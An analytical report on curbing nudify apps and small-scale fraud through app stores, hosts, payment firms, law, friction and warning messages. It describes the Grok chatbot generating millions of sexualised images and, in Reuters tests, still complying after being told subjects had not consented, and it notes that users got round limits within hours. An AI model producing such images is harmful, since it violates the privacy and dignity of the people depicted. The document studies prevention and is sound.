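The Apple account with parental controls downloaded 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. TTP had set the controls to allow only apps rated for a 13-year-old and to ask a parent account to approve each download. The age filter failed because both stores rely on developers to describe their own apps. The test can't show how many real parents would have approved these downloads, but a parent who saw a "photo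 editor" rated for teenagers would have had little reason to refuse.

By June the stores had stopped showing apps that advertised nudification, but in October they still carried apps that could do it. Blocking a word is easy, but finding out what an app does requires opening and testing it. An advocacy group tested apps by hand, and the stores could do the same for every image editor they carry. They would have to repeat the test after each update, since some developers add the feature once Apple has approved the app. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites, including apps that looked innocent until someone installed them.

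TTP's totals for the 135 apps are 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide. These cover every use of the apps, including ordinary photo retouching. A similar investigation that TTP published in January 2026 covered 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Revenue from nudification can hardly have grown 33-fold in nine months, so most of the difference must come from popular general-purpose apps in the October sample. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) adds that the count includes apps that could put a person in a bikini or lingerie, as well as those that generated nudity.

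Campaigners have already misstated the revenue figure. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that Apple and Google made the $3.9 billion themselves, but that is the apps' revenue, of which the stores take a commission. TTP doesn't estimate how much of it came from nudification.

The stores' behaviour during 2026 is a reasonable test of the idea of super controllers. After TTP's January investigation, both stores deleted most of the apps it had named. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several more in July after it was accused in legal action of allowing them. In October, three days after TTP asked Apple for comment, the company banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. Apple removed another 19 apps after an investigation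 exposed the disguised network, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

This timing suggests that publicity and lawsuits prompt the stores to remove apps. The stores may also remove apps that nobody has written about, but outsiders can't see how many. The pressure seems to have been better at getting particular apps removed than at getting the stores to look for others. Removal also comes too late for people who already have the app, since TTP found that apps kept working on its test phones after the stores had taken them down.

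### Hosts, payment firms and referral links

The companies that keep a site running have power over somebody who already knows its address, while search engines and app stores have little. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) sort the technologies behind synthetic intimate imagery into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors. They argue that removing one image, model or app at a time won't stop new ones from appearing, because the rest of the supply chain remains.

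ISD's survey shows where that supply chain depends on a few companies. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites (58 percent), and the hosting company Vercel served 28. Namecheap had registered the addresses of 65 sites. ISD stresses that it has no evidence these companies knew what the sites were for.

A company's share of the sites doesn't equal its power over them, because operators can move. Suppose that Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites and each took two days to find a replacement. If visits were spread evenly across the 181 sites, the loss over 90 days would be

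0.58 × 2 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percent. A refusal that several providers kept up together could do much more. The deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed for good in 2025 after a service provider withdrew. Losing a web address may also hurt for longer than losing a host, because regular visitors' bookmarks stop working. But among 28 sites that ISD studied closely, it found at least a dozen groups of addresses that seemed to share an operator, so some operators already have a spare.

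Payment firms have less power to intervene than the logos at the checkout suggest. ISD found references to Square on 39 sites and to PayPal on 20, but did not confirm that either company handled payments there. On the sites it examined closely, some card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so the customer saw a familiar form but the card company may not have known what the money was for. Some sites accept Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple or Google, so the two app stores sometimes also act as payment firms.

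The first few images are usually free, so a pupil who wants a single picture may never pay. Cutting off payments would therefore do little to stop that pupil directly. It would mainly reduce the operators' income, including the money they use to attract new customers.

Some of that spending goes to customers, who can earn free credits when somebody else buys through a referral link they posted. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content, covering 165 days in 2025. They found 3,683 that mentioned at least one of 54 commercial nudify apps, and two-thirds of these contained a referral link. Most promoters posted only a few times, and none of the ten most active had been banned from the communities they posted in.

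In October 2025 the company behind the most-mentioned app gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues take this as evidence that action by a provider can reduce promotion. The evidence covers only one app, some users moved to alternatives, and the company was presumably protecting its own money. But the drop suggests that people promoted the app largely for the credits. Reddit could remove much of that incentive by blocking referral links to these apps, without identifying each promoter.

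The same researchers analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan, where users mostly prefer to run models on their own computers. By their text-based count, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in reply. Cui and colleagues, who matched faces, found a rate of 23 percent. Even at that rate, an unskilled person who asks strangers for a fake usually gets nothing, which makes ready-made tools more important.

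Medeiros and colleagues also suggest disrupting "educators", the users who teach others. Of 71 named users who started posting images during the study, 40 (56 percent) had previously interacted with an educator. The equivalent figure for users who never made an image is missing. If it were also 56 percent, contact with an educator would not help explain why some users started posting.

### What the law requires

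Legislators are super controllers too, and in 2026 British and American law gave some of these companies new reasons to act. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to let victims report such images. *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted in the Hays Post, says platforms must remove a reported image and its copies within 48 hours. The FTC enforces this part of the Act, and victims can tell it when a platform fails to comply.

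Visible enforcement has been modest so far. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. The Act also does not cover most of the supply chain. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it applies to people who post the images and platforms that host them, but not to those who build or promote the tools. Platforms have to remove an image only after someone has found and reported it. This duty does not help when a pupil shows a fake to friends on his phone, because no platform is hosting the image.

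The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The offence appears to be in force, but there has been little time for prosecutions since the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers tools for generating CSAM. In July, the government's copy of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* still marked that offence "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

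The Act also requires companies to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, though its provisions take effect at different times and this one may not be in force yet. The text in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) extends the complaints rules to search engines. It defines the relevant content as illegally shared intimate images, so a victim could complain about an image in the search results but apparently not about a link to the tool that made it.

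A legal duty does little if nobody expects to be penalized for ignoring it. Since July 2025, British law has required sites with pornographic content to check visitors' ages properly, yet ISD found such checks on only two of the 163 sites. In the earlier formula, *p* was close to zero for most of the sites' operators.

It is hard to raise *p* for operators who can't be found. Registration records hid the owners of 80 percent of the addresses. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. Apple, Google and Cloudflare are much easier to find, but the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't require app stores to assess the risk of illegal content, though it requires this of search engines and social platforms. ISD recommends extending the requirement to app stores. The case for this is strong because two companies run the main stores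 and can already remove any app.

The main worry about such laws is that they could also cover legitimate software. In July 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun nudify apps but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A general photo editor can often turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude unless its developer prevents it, so a ban on everything capable of nudification could cover much ordinary software.

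The British offence is worded more narrowly, because it covers things made or supplied "for use as" a generator of these images. That wording fits a website that openly offers to undress people. The developer of a general editor could argue that it was meant for something else, but that would be hard to argue if the developer had hidden the undressing feature from Apple's reviewers.

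## Friction: raising the effort and cost of an attempt

People can misuse many ordinary products, such as photo editors and refund forms, but banning those products would hurt the far larger number who use them honestly. A company can instead add friction, which makes an action harder but not impossible by requiring effort, time, money or identification. For example, a company that runs an image editor could charge a dollar, or make new users wait a day before they can edit a photo of a person.

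Blocking differs from friction because an image editor that will not undress anyone stops the user however much they want the picture. Detection raises the chance that someone identifies the offender, and punishment increases what the offender then suffers. Asking for identification combines friction and detection, since showing a passport takes a few minutes and leaves a name for the police to find. Situational crime prevention works on effort and the risk of capture but, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes, does not try to change the punishment.

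### Why a small cost might be enough

The decision to offend can be written as a rule. A person makes an attempt if

*b* > *e* + *p* × *k*

where *b* is the benefit they expect, *e* is the effort and expense, *p* is the chance, as they see it, that someone catches them, and *k* is what that would cost them. (The first version of this formula used a single term, *r*, for *p* × *k*.) Friction raises *e*, detection raises *p*, and punishment raises *k*.

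Suppose a fake nude of a classmate is worth $3 to a bored pupil. Making it takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If he were sure to be caught, he would pay $1,000 to avoid it, but he thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, so the risk adds another dollar. He goes ahead, because $3 is more than $1.50. If the app charged $2, his total cost would be $3.50 and he wouldn't bother.

Small obstacles prevent many attempts if two premises are true. The first is that many low-resource individual offenders want the result only mildly, as this pupil does. This is a factual claim and needs evidence. The second is that a small obstacle deters people who want something only mildly. This follows almost directly from the rule, provided that people notice the obstacle and have no other route that is just as easy.

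Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a free image editor, and that the most each would pay to do so is spread evenly from $0 to $20. A $5 charge deters the 250 people whose limit is below $5, and a $10 charge deters 500. A fraudster who expects to make $5,000 with a forged document will readily pay either charge.

The even spread is a convenient assumption. If half of the 1,000 were just curious and would pay less than a dollar, a $1 charge would deter 500 people, and raising it further would deter far fewer. The first dollar may also deter more people than its size suggests, because a fourteen-year-old has to find a card to pay it with. Operators of nudify sites seem to understand this, since most of the sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey gave away the first few images.

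### Motorcycle thieves without helmets

Some of the best evidence that small obstacles can deter crime comes from a road-safety law. West Germany required helmets on faster motorcycles from January 1976 and on slower ones from July 1978, but riders faced no penalty for going without one until police began issuing on-the-spot fines in August 1980. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, used police records to examine the effect on motorcycle thefts.

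The helmet rules did not affect the theft rate until the fines began. The rate then fell a little further every year or so, and by 1986 thefts per 1,000 registered motorcycles were below 40 percent of their 1980 level. There were about 100,000 fewer thefts in 1986 than in 1980.

Thefts probably fell because someone who comes across an easily stolen motorcycle on the way home is seldom carrying a helmet. A rider without one attracted little notice while many others rode bareheaded, but a good deal once fines had made bareheaded riders rare. According to the German road research institute BASt, nearly all riders have worn helmets since the mid-1980s. The gradual fall in thefts fits this explanation, because a bareheaded thief became more conspicuous each year.

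All other thefts rose by 21 percent over the same period, from 1.86 million to 2.26 million, so a general decline in crime can't explain the result. The thieves didn't simply take other vehicles either. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, much as they had been rising before the fines. Recorded bicycle thefts were more than 50,000 lower in 1986 than in 1980, though a change in household insurance may have discouraged some owners from reporting them. Helmet laws had similar effects elsewhere. In London, motorcycle thefts fell from 5,280 in the year before the 1973 law to 3,997 in the year after it. In Dutch surveys, the share of people reporting such a theft fell from 10.0 percent in 1974 to 6.4 percent in 1975, the year the Netherlands introduced its law.

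A motorcycle is worth a lot of money, but a teenager who takes one to get home gets only the ride, which isn't worth much planning. Mayhew and colleagues expected a helmet requirement to have little effect on thieves who meant to sell or keep the motorcycle, since they could bring a helmet along with their other tools.

The study supports the first premise less strongly than the conclusion. Mayhew and colleagues had no data on why people stole motorcycles. They inferred from the size of the fall that perhaps most thefts were for joyriding or a ride home, so the fall can't also be independent evidence that most thieves cared only mildly. A thief also needs to have a helmet with him at the right moment, whereas someone at home can buy a subscription in a minute. Digital friction that nominally costs the same may therefore deter fewer people.

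### Grok in January 2026

A far larger test of friction took place on the social network X, where xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a public account. In December 2025 users could reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users didn't have to get round any safeguard, and they paid nothing. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 95 percent of the messages to Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts.

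Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Low effort can explain only part of this 14-fold rise. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* says the feature launched on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, and that picture and every public image after it advertised what Grok could do.

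The best-known estimate of the sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count of sexualised images in the sample as 12,995. Scaling up gives

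12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

With a sample this large, chance would move the estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The definition affects it much more. The group counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It didn't establish whether the person had consented, so some of the three million were probably not abusive synthetic intimate imagery. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, using two AI models and some checks by hand, and cautiously estimated 1.8 million in nine days.

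On 9 January, X then limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that this block also applied to paying subscribers.

| Dates | What happened | Measurement |
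|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Before Musk's post | 311,762 images in nine days |
| 31 December – 8 January | Free to use on X | More than 4.4 million images in nine days |
| From 9 January | Subscribers only on X | Verified users' share of images rose from 22% to nearly all |
| 13–14 January | Just before or around the announced block | Share showing people in minimal clothing under 10%, down from about half |
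| 14–16 January | Reuters tested the separate chatbot | Sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| 27–28 January | Reuters tested it again | Sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts |

### Price, identification and blocking

The limit to subscribers should have greatly reduced the number of images made on X itself. If verified users made 22 percent of the images before the limit and continued at the same rate, and nobody else subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78 percent. Conger and colleagues report a significant fall but give no count for the days after the limit, so their report can't confirm that figure.

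Even a fall of that size would have left about 970,000 images in nine days (22% of 4.4 million), three times as many as Grok had posted in the nine days before the surge. The new rule cost existing subscribers nothing extra, because they had already paid for other reasons. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that St. Clair's own subscription had cost $8 a month, which is 20 cents per image for somebody who makes 40 a month.

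People could also generate pictures without paying. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still produced them without a subscription, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that users had found ways around the limit on X itself within hours. The app's pictures were private, though, so an offender who wanted an audience had to take the small extra step of posting them himself, and the image no longer appeared automatically under the woman's own post.

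A subscription may also deter people because it identifies them. Suppose a user thinks a card on file raises his chance of getting caught from 0.1 to 1 percent, and he would pay $2,000 to avoid getting caught. The added risk would deter him as much as an $18 charge, more than twice the $8 monthly fee. A user who expects the police to do nothing, as most of the men in the Australian interviews could reasonably have expected, would care only about the fee. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert whom Nolan interviewed, doubted that payment details would identify many perpetrators, because people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. He added that identification helps only after someone has made the image.

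The change in the images' content is better evidence for blocking. Around half of the images in AI Forensics' late-December sample showed people in minimal clothing, and by 13–14 January fewer than 10 percent did. A fee reduces how many images people make, but it wouldn't obviously change their content so much unless the people who left had been asking for very different pictures. More likely, xAI had begun to refuse requests for images of people in minimal clothing shortly before it said so. Users may also have become more careful, since regulators in several countries had opened investigations by then and Musk had warned on 3 January of consequences for illegal content.

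Before the changes, about 53 of every 100 images showed people in minimal clothing. If the fee had cut the total to 22 without altering the mix, about 12 such images would have remained. At the later share of under 10 percent, at most about two would have. On these rough assumptions, the fee removed more of these images than the refusals did, but only because it came first. The refusals then removed most of those that remained.

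The refusals worked only where xAI applied them. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualized images in the earlier volume, but the Grok chatbot still made them. After the announcement, nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other to the chatbot, in many cases telling it that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it complied in 45 of 55 attempts, and two weeks later in 29 of 43. The drop from 82 to 67 percent could be chance with so few attempts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly the same requests, so such a block was technically possible.

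An experiment could separate the effect of price from that of identification. A company would keep its refusals on for everyone, so that nobody received an abusive image, and randomly assign new users to four groups. One group would get the editor free without identification, one would need to pay a small prepaid fee, one would need to pass an identity check, and one would need to do both. The company would count how many people in each group asked for a sexual image of a real person. X's records could also provide part of the answer. The UK regulator Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes collecting extensive evidence from the company, but the case was still open in October 2026, without a finding.

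### Asking for the lamp back

A shop can add friction to refund fraud by asking the customer to return the goods. The customer who faked a crack in a $40 lamp wanted both the lamp and the money. If he has to send the lamp back, the shop can see that it is intact. He could break it first, but then he would only get his $40 back, and he would still have to pack the lamp. Requiring a return therefore raises the effort and removes the profit, however good the generated photo is.

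Older evidence suggests that rules like this can work. The criminologist Dennis Challinger reported in 1996 that refunds fell after Australian shops began to require proof of purchase. Some of the fall may have come from honest customers who had lost their receipts, so it may overstate the effect on fraud. Johannes Knutsson and Eckart Kühlhorn described a steep fall in cheque fraud in Sweden in the 1970s, after stricter rules on identifying people who paid by cheque. Because those rules required identification but no extra payment, they are a better guide to the effect of identification than the Grok subscription.

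Returns are expensive, however. If each return costs $15 in postage and handling, asking for all 1,000 lamps back would cost $15,000. If 30 of the 1,000 claims are false, as in the earlier example, this would save at most $1,200.

The shop could instead ask for a random one in five, which would cost $3,000. A dishonest customer would then have an 80 percent chance of a $40 refund, worth $32 on average, and a 20 percent chance of having to produce the lamp. If losing his account and being known as a cheat would cost him $200, that risk costs him $40 on average, so the fraud no longer pays. The scheme still costs more than 30 false claims do. It makes sense only if false claims would otherwise rise above 75 in 1,000, or if the shop can concentrate its requests on customers who claim unusually often.

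Shops also worry about losing sales. In 2016, Narayan Janakiraman and colleagues combined the results of 21 papers on return policies and found that lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Policies that required less money or effort from customers were among those that encouraged people to buy. A shop that makes every customer post back broken glass to get a refund may lose more in sales to honest buyers than it saves by preventing fraud.

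### Slowing down a bank payment

Someone who impersonates a friend or a landlord usually needs the victim to make a bank transfer. Most of the friction that banks add at this point falls on the victim, who enters the payment.

A payee-name check compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and tells the customer if they differ. The largest British banks introduced it in 2020. It is a particular obstacle for a low-resource individual offender, who probably has only his own bank account. If he pretends to be the victim's daughter, his own name appears on the screen. An organised group can look for a money mule with a suitable account, or open one in the name of a plausible company. The check does not stop a seller who uses his real name and never sends the goods, and an impostor can invent a reason why the account belongs to someone else.

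A delay gives the victim time to talk to somebody. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Suppose that on each day there is a 20 percent chance that the victim rings the real daughter or has second thoughts. Over four days the chance is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent,

so a £1,000 scam is worth only about £410 to the offender. He has to do nothing extra, but he has to keep the story going, and he may have to answer questions that he hadn't prepared for.

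Warnings on the payment screen cost the bank very little but probably achieve little. Victims see them after the offender has won their trust, and the offender can tell them in advance to ignore the warning. Customers who see the same warning before routine payments also learn to click past it. A bank could keep the warning for unusual payments and ask a specific question, such as whether someone has told the customer to lie about the reason for the transfer.

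National figures are a poor guide to whether these measures work. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put losses from scams in which customers authorised the payment themselves at £421 million in 2020, £583 million in 2021 and £451 million in 2024. Losses rose by 39 percent in the year after the large banks introduced name checks, and later fell most of the way back. But the pandemic had also moved much of people's shopping and social life online, banks were improving several defences at once, and some victims had become more likely to get their money back. The totals also mix lone offenders with organised groups. Banks could learn much more by delaying a random half of borderline payments and comparing how many customers in each group later reported a scam.

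### Offenders who pay anyway

The usual objection is that friction stops only people who weren't very dangerous. Determined offenders pay the fee, buy the helmet or wait the four days, and a man who has harassed a former partner for years is unlikely to stop because of an $8 subscription.

A measure that mainly deters casual offenders can look more effective than it is. Suppose that 950 casual users of an image editor would make one abusive image each, and that 50 obsessive users would make 40 each, for a total of 2,950. A fee that deters 250 of the casual users cuts the number of offenders by a quarter but the number of images by only 8.5 percent. Companies that report the effect of a fee should therefore count images and victims as well as accounts.

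But the casual users' victims matter too. A girl whose classmate made one fake nude of her on a whim is harmed even if the typical image comes from someone more persistent. With 250 fewer offenders, schools, moderators and police also have fewer cases and can give more attention to the rest. The objection is a good reason to add other measures against persistent offenders, but not to leave the tool free for everyone else. A separate and more serious question is how many of the 250 would just use another tool.

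When the product itself makes the abusive image, charging a fee also means that the company earns money from the abuse. According to Nolan, the British prime minister's spokesperson objected that the limit on Grok merely made people pay for a feature that could still produce illegal pictures. This criticism seems right, because a company that can recognise a request to undress a real person has no good reason to charge for it instead of refusing. Friction is more useful where honest and dishonest requests look the same, as with refund claims or bank transfers.

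AI may also reduce some kinds of friction. A long form discourages people because it is tedious, and an AI agent that fills in forms removes the tedium for honest and dishonest users alike. But an agent can't take an item to the post office, and an identity check still removes the user's anonymity. Companies that rely on tedium will probably have to replace it with friction that software can't remove.

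### What honest users pay

Friction affects everyone who uses a service, and offenders are usually a small minority. Suppose an image editor has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 would misuse it, and that honest users' willingness to pay is also spread evenly from $0 to $20. The $5 charge then deters 250 offenders and 24,750 honest users, or 99 honest users for every offender. The other 74,250 honest users pay $371,250 in total.

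It also disproportionately puts off people with little money or no bank card. Identity checks cause other problems. A woman hiding from a violent partner may have good reason not to give her name to another company, and hackers can steal the passports a company stores. Restricting a tool may also hurt subscribers. Calcalist reports that some paying users of Grok's image generator complained that their quotas had fallen by as much as 80 percent, though these were Reddit posts and the cuts may have had more to do with demand than abuse.

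Companies can reduce this burden by adding friction only to the risky step. If the editor in the example stayed free for landscapes, pets and product photos, and charged only for altering a person's body or clothes, perhaps 4,000 honest users would face the charge. It would then deter about 1,000 of them along with the same 250 offenders, or four honest users per offender instead of 99. Similarly, a bank can delay a first payment to a new account but process monthly rent at once, and a shop can pay a customer's first small claim immediately but ask for the item back on the third.

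## Warnings at the moment of decision

A warning is among the least disruptive safeguards a company can add to a risky step. For example, someone who asks for an abusive image sees a message that this is illegal or hurts people, then decides whether to continue. An honest user who gets the message by mistake loses a few seconds, which is much less harmful than a fee or a wrongly closed account.

Warnings can work by raising the risk that a person perceives, by removing an excuse, or by offering another course. To cover all of these, the rule for when a person makes an attempt needs two more terms:

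*b* − *e* − *p* × *k* − *g* > *a*

Here *b* is still the benefit, *e* the effort, *p* the perceived chance of getting caught and *k* the loss from getting caught. The new terms are *g*, the guilt the person expects to feel, and *a*, the value of whatever they would do instead.

The bored pupil in the earlier example felt no guilt and had nothing better to do, and he went ahead because the benefit to him exceeded the expected cost by $1.50. If a message about the police raises his estimate of the chance of getting caught from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the expected cost rises by $2 and he stops. A message about what such pictures do to people might raise his guilt, *g*, if he had been telling himself it was only a joke. A link to somebody he could talk to might raise *a*, the value of his alternatives.

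The best field evidence comes from a different offence, searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where search engines and charities have used warnings for more than a decade.

### Decoy websites

A team led by the Australian criminal lawyer Jeremy Prichard tested warnings on people who didn't know they were being studied. The researchers set up a men's fitness website with an advertisement for a fake pornography site, a decoy known as a honeypot. A computer randomly sent people who clicked on the advertisement either straight to the fake site's front page or to a warning first.

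*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes the first trial, which used an advertisement for performers who had only just reached adulthood as a legal substitute for CSAM. Of the people who saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter the site, compared with 50 percent of those warned that police might be monitoring or that the material might be illegal.

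The second trial is closer to image abuse. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran advertisements offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning read "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18" and named Australia's online safety regulator as its source. One version added a short animation of a man uploading a picture and then being arrested.

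| Group | People | Reached the front page | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 (43%) |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 (38%) |

Both warnings reduced entry by more than chance would explain, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Among people who clicked past a warning, 79 percent then entered, compared with 64 percent of the unwarned people who reached the same page. One would expect this if the warning mainly turned away the least keen people.

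The comparison group saw no extra page, so the trial can't separate the effect of the warning's text from the effect of the interruption. A page that said only "click to continue" might also have turned some visitors away. The trial measured clicks on "enter", which led to a false maintenance notice. Nobody uploaded a picture, and some of the men probably just wanted free pornography. The researchers also couldn't see whether those who turned back went to a real site instead.

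A third trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), randomly assigned 474 men to see a deterrent message, a therapeutic message or no message. According to the summary in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026), messages that pointed to confidential therapy deterred about as many people as threats did. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works, rates warnings of this kind "Effective". That rating seems fair for getting people to turn back from one page.

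### When the search fails anyway

On the decoy site, a visitor could ignore the warning and continue. Pornhub and Google try to keep CSAM out of their results whether or not they show a message, so studies of their warnings measure what a message adds after a search has failed.

Pornhub began showing British users a warning after suspected CSAM searches in February 2021. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten replies that directed people to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline run by a British charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that in 82 percent of the sessions with a warning, the user made no later search that set off another.

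This figure counts sessions, although people often quote it as the share of users who stopped. A session lasted as long as a cookie stayed in one browser, which was usually less than a day. Someone who came back on another device or in a private window counted as a new session.

The 82 percent figure also has no comparison group. If 75 percent of such sessions would have contained only one of these searches without the warning and chatbot, the two together would account for 7 percentage points. A person might also stop because the search returned nothing useful, and then try another website. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that possibility but could not check it.

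Suspected CSAM searches made up 0.101 percent of all Pornhub searches in July 2021, when the site showed only the warning, and 0.080 percent in July 2022, with the chatbot. In July 2023, with the chatbot switched off, the share was 0.088 percent. This suggests the chatbot helped a little. But after Pornhub switched it back on that August, the share was not distinguishable from its level in the original warning-only period, though the data cover only a few weeks after the switch. The data start five months after the first warning appeared, so they can't show the effect of the warning itself.

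Google's study has a proper comparison group. Google has shown a box above the results of apparent CSAM searches since 2013, and in most countries the box mainly told people how to report the material. On 12 February 2025 it introduced a version that stresses the consequences of looking for CSAM and puts confidential help first. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that got the new box with five that had no box before or after. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

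effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

*T* is the share of sessions with a repeat CSAM search in the nine countries, *C* is the same share in the other five, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the switch. To take an invented example, if the share fell from 40 to 35 percent in the nine countries and from 40 to 38.8 percent in the other five, the effect would be −3.8 points. The researchers found an effect of that size in a sample of about 1.07 million sessions, with a 95 percent interval from −5.0 to −2.6.

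The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups alike, but not events that affected only one. In the fifth week, Danes searched for news about a former politician arrested over CSAM, and the measured effect shrank for a while. The researchers also had less than four weeks of data from before the switch, a short time to check that the two groups were moving in parallel.

The nine countries already had a warning, so 3.8 points is the gain from replacing an older message with a better one. The gain over no message could be larger. But the study followed people only on Google and only until the end of a session. As Umbach and colleagues point out, someone who gave up looks the same in the logs as someone who closed Google and opened the Tor browser, which gives access to the dark web.

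### Who clicks for help

Offering people another course of action works only if they take it, and most don't. In Google's nine countries, 0.73 percent of sessions included a click on a link to a helping service. In the UK, where the old box already had such a link, the share rose from 0.5 percent in the month before the redesign to 1.7 percent in the month after. On Pornhub, about 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 490 recorded visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one visit per 5,700 displays.

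The click rate was far higher on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Ó Ciardha and colleagues compared the 70 days before and after the search engine changed its warnings in 2025. Clicks on help links rose from 8.73 percent of warnings to 15.67 percent. One likely reason for these high rates is that the warning replaced the search results, leaving little else to click on, whereas Google's box sits above a page of other links.

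The engine rotated nine messages by day, and on every tenth day it chose one at random for each search. Those random days allow the fairest comparison between messages. Users clicked on 12.17 percent of warnings that carried a neutral description of the self-help programme. The message with the highest click rate said that such images harm children and that searching for them adds to the harm. Its odds of a click were 1.76 times those of the neutral message, which equates to a click rate of roughly 20 percent.

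Even the neutral message did 3.4 points better than the old warning, which had a more cluttered layout. That is about half of the total rise of 6.9 points, so simplifying the layout may have mattered as much as changing the words.

The new messages had no detectable effect on how many CSAM searches people made. The estimated odds that a search would set off a warning fell by 8 percent, but the interval runs from a 25 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. The engine doesn't track individuals, so the study can't show whether the people who clicked searched less afterwards or searched elsewhere. A click also doesn't show that anyone completed the programme.

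The harm message's success is a little surprising, because people who ranked hypothetical warnings in an earlier study expected messages about distress and self-control to be best at getting someone to seek help. On the Tor engine, messages about distress did worst of the eight that tried to persuade. A company that picks its wording by survey could easily choose a less effective message.

Small design choices can greatly affect how many people act on a warning. Smith, Frost and Fisher (2026), in *Trigger for change*, report that during the pandemic Google simplified its British warning and accidentally removed the link to Stop It Now. Visits from the warning fell from about 200 a week to none, and came back when Google restored the link.

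Warnings also become less effective over time. On Pornhub, requests for information about the helpline fell faster than the searches that triggered the chatbot, and the click rate has also declined on the file-storage service Mega. People probably learn to ignore a familiar message, as bank customers do. Changing the message can help. After Bing reworded its warning, the British click rate rose by 47 percent.

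Smith and colleagues work for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which promotes these warnings, and they describe 70 million displays over two years as 70 million intercepted attempts to cause harm. This is an overstatement, because a curious person, a student or a mistaken filter can also trigger a display, and the same user can trigger many. The figure also doesn't measure what users did after seeing the warning.

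### Reasons to expect the same from nudify tools

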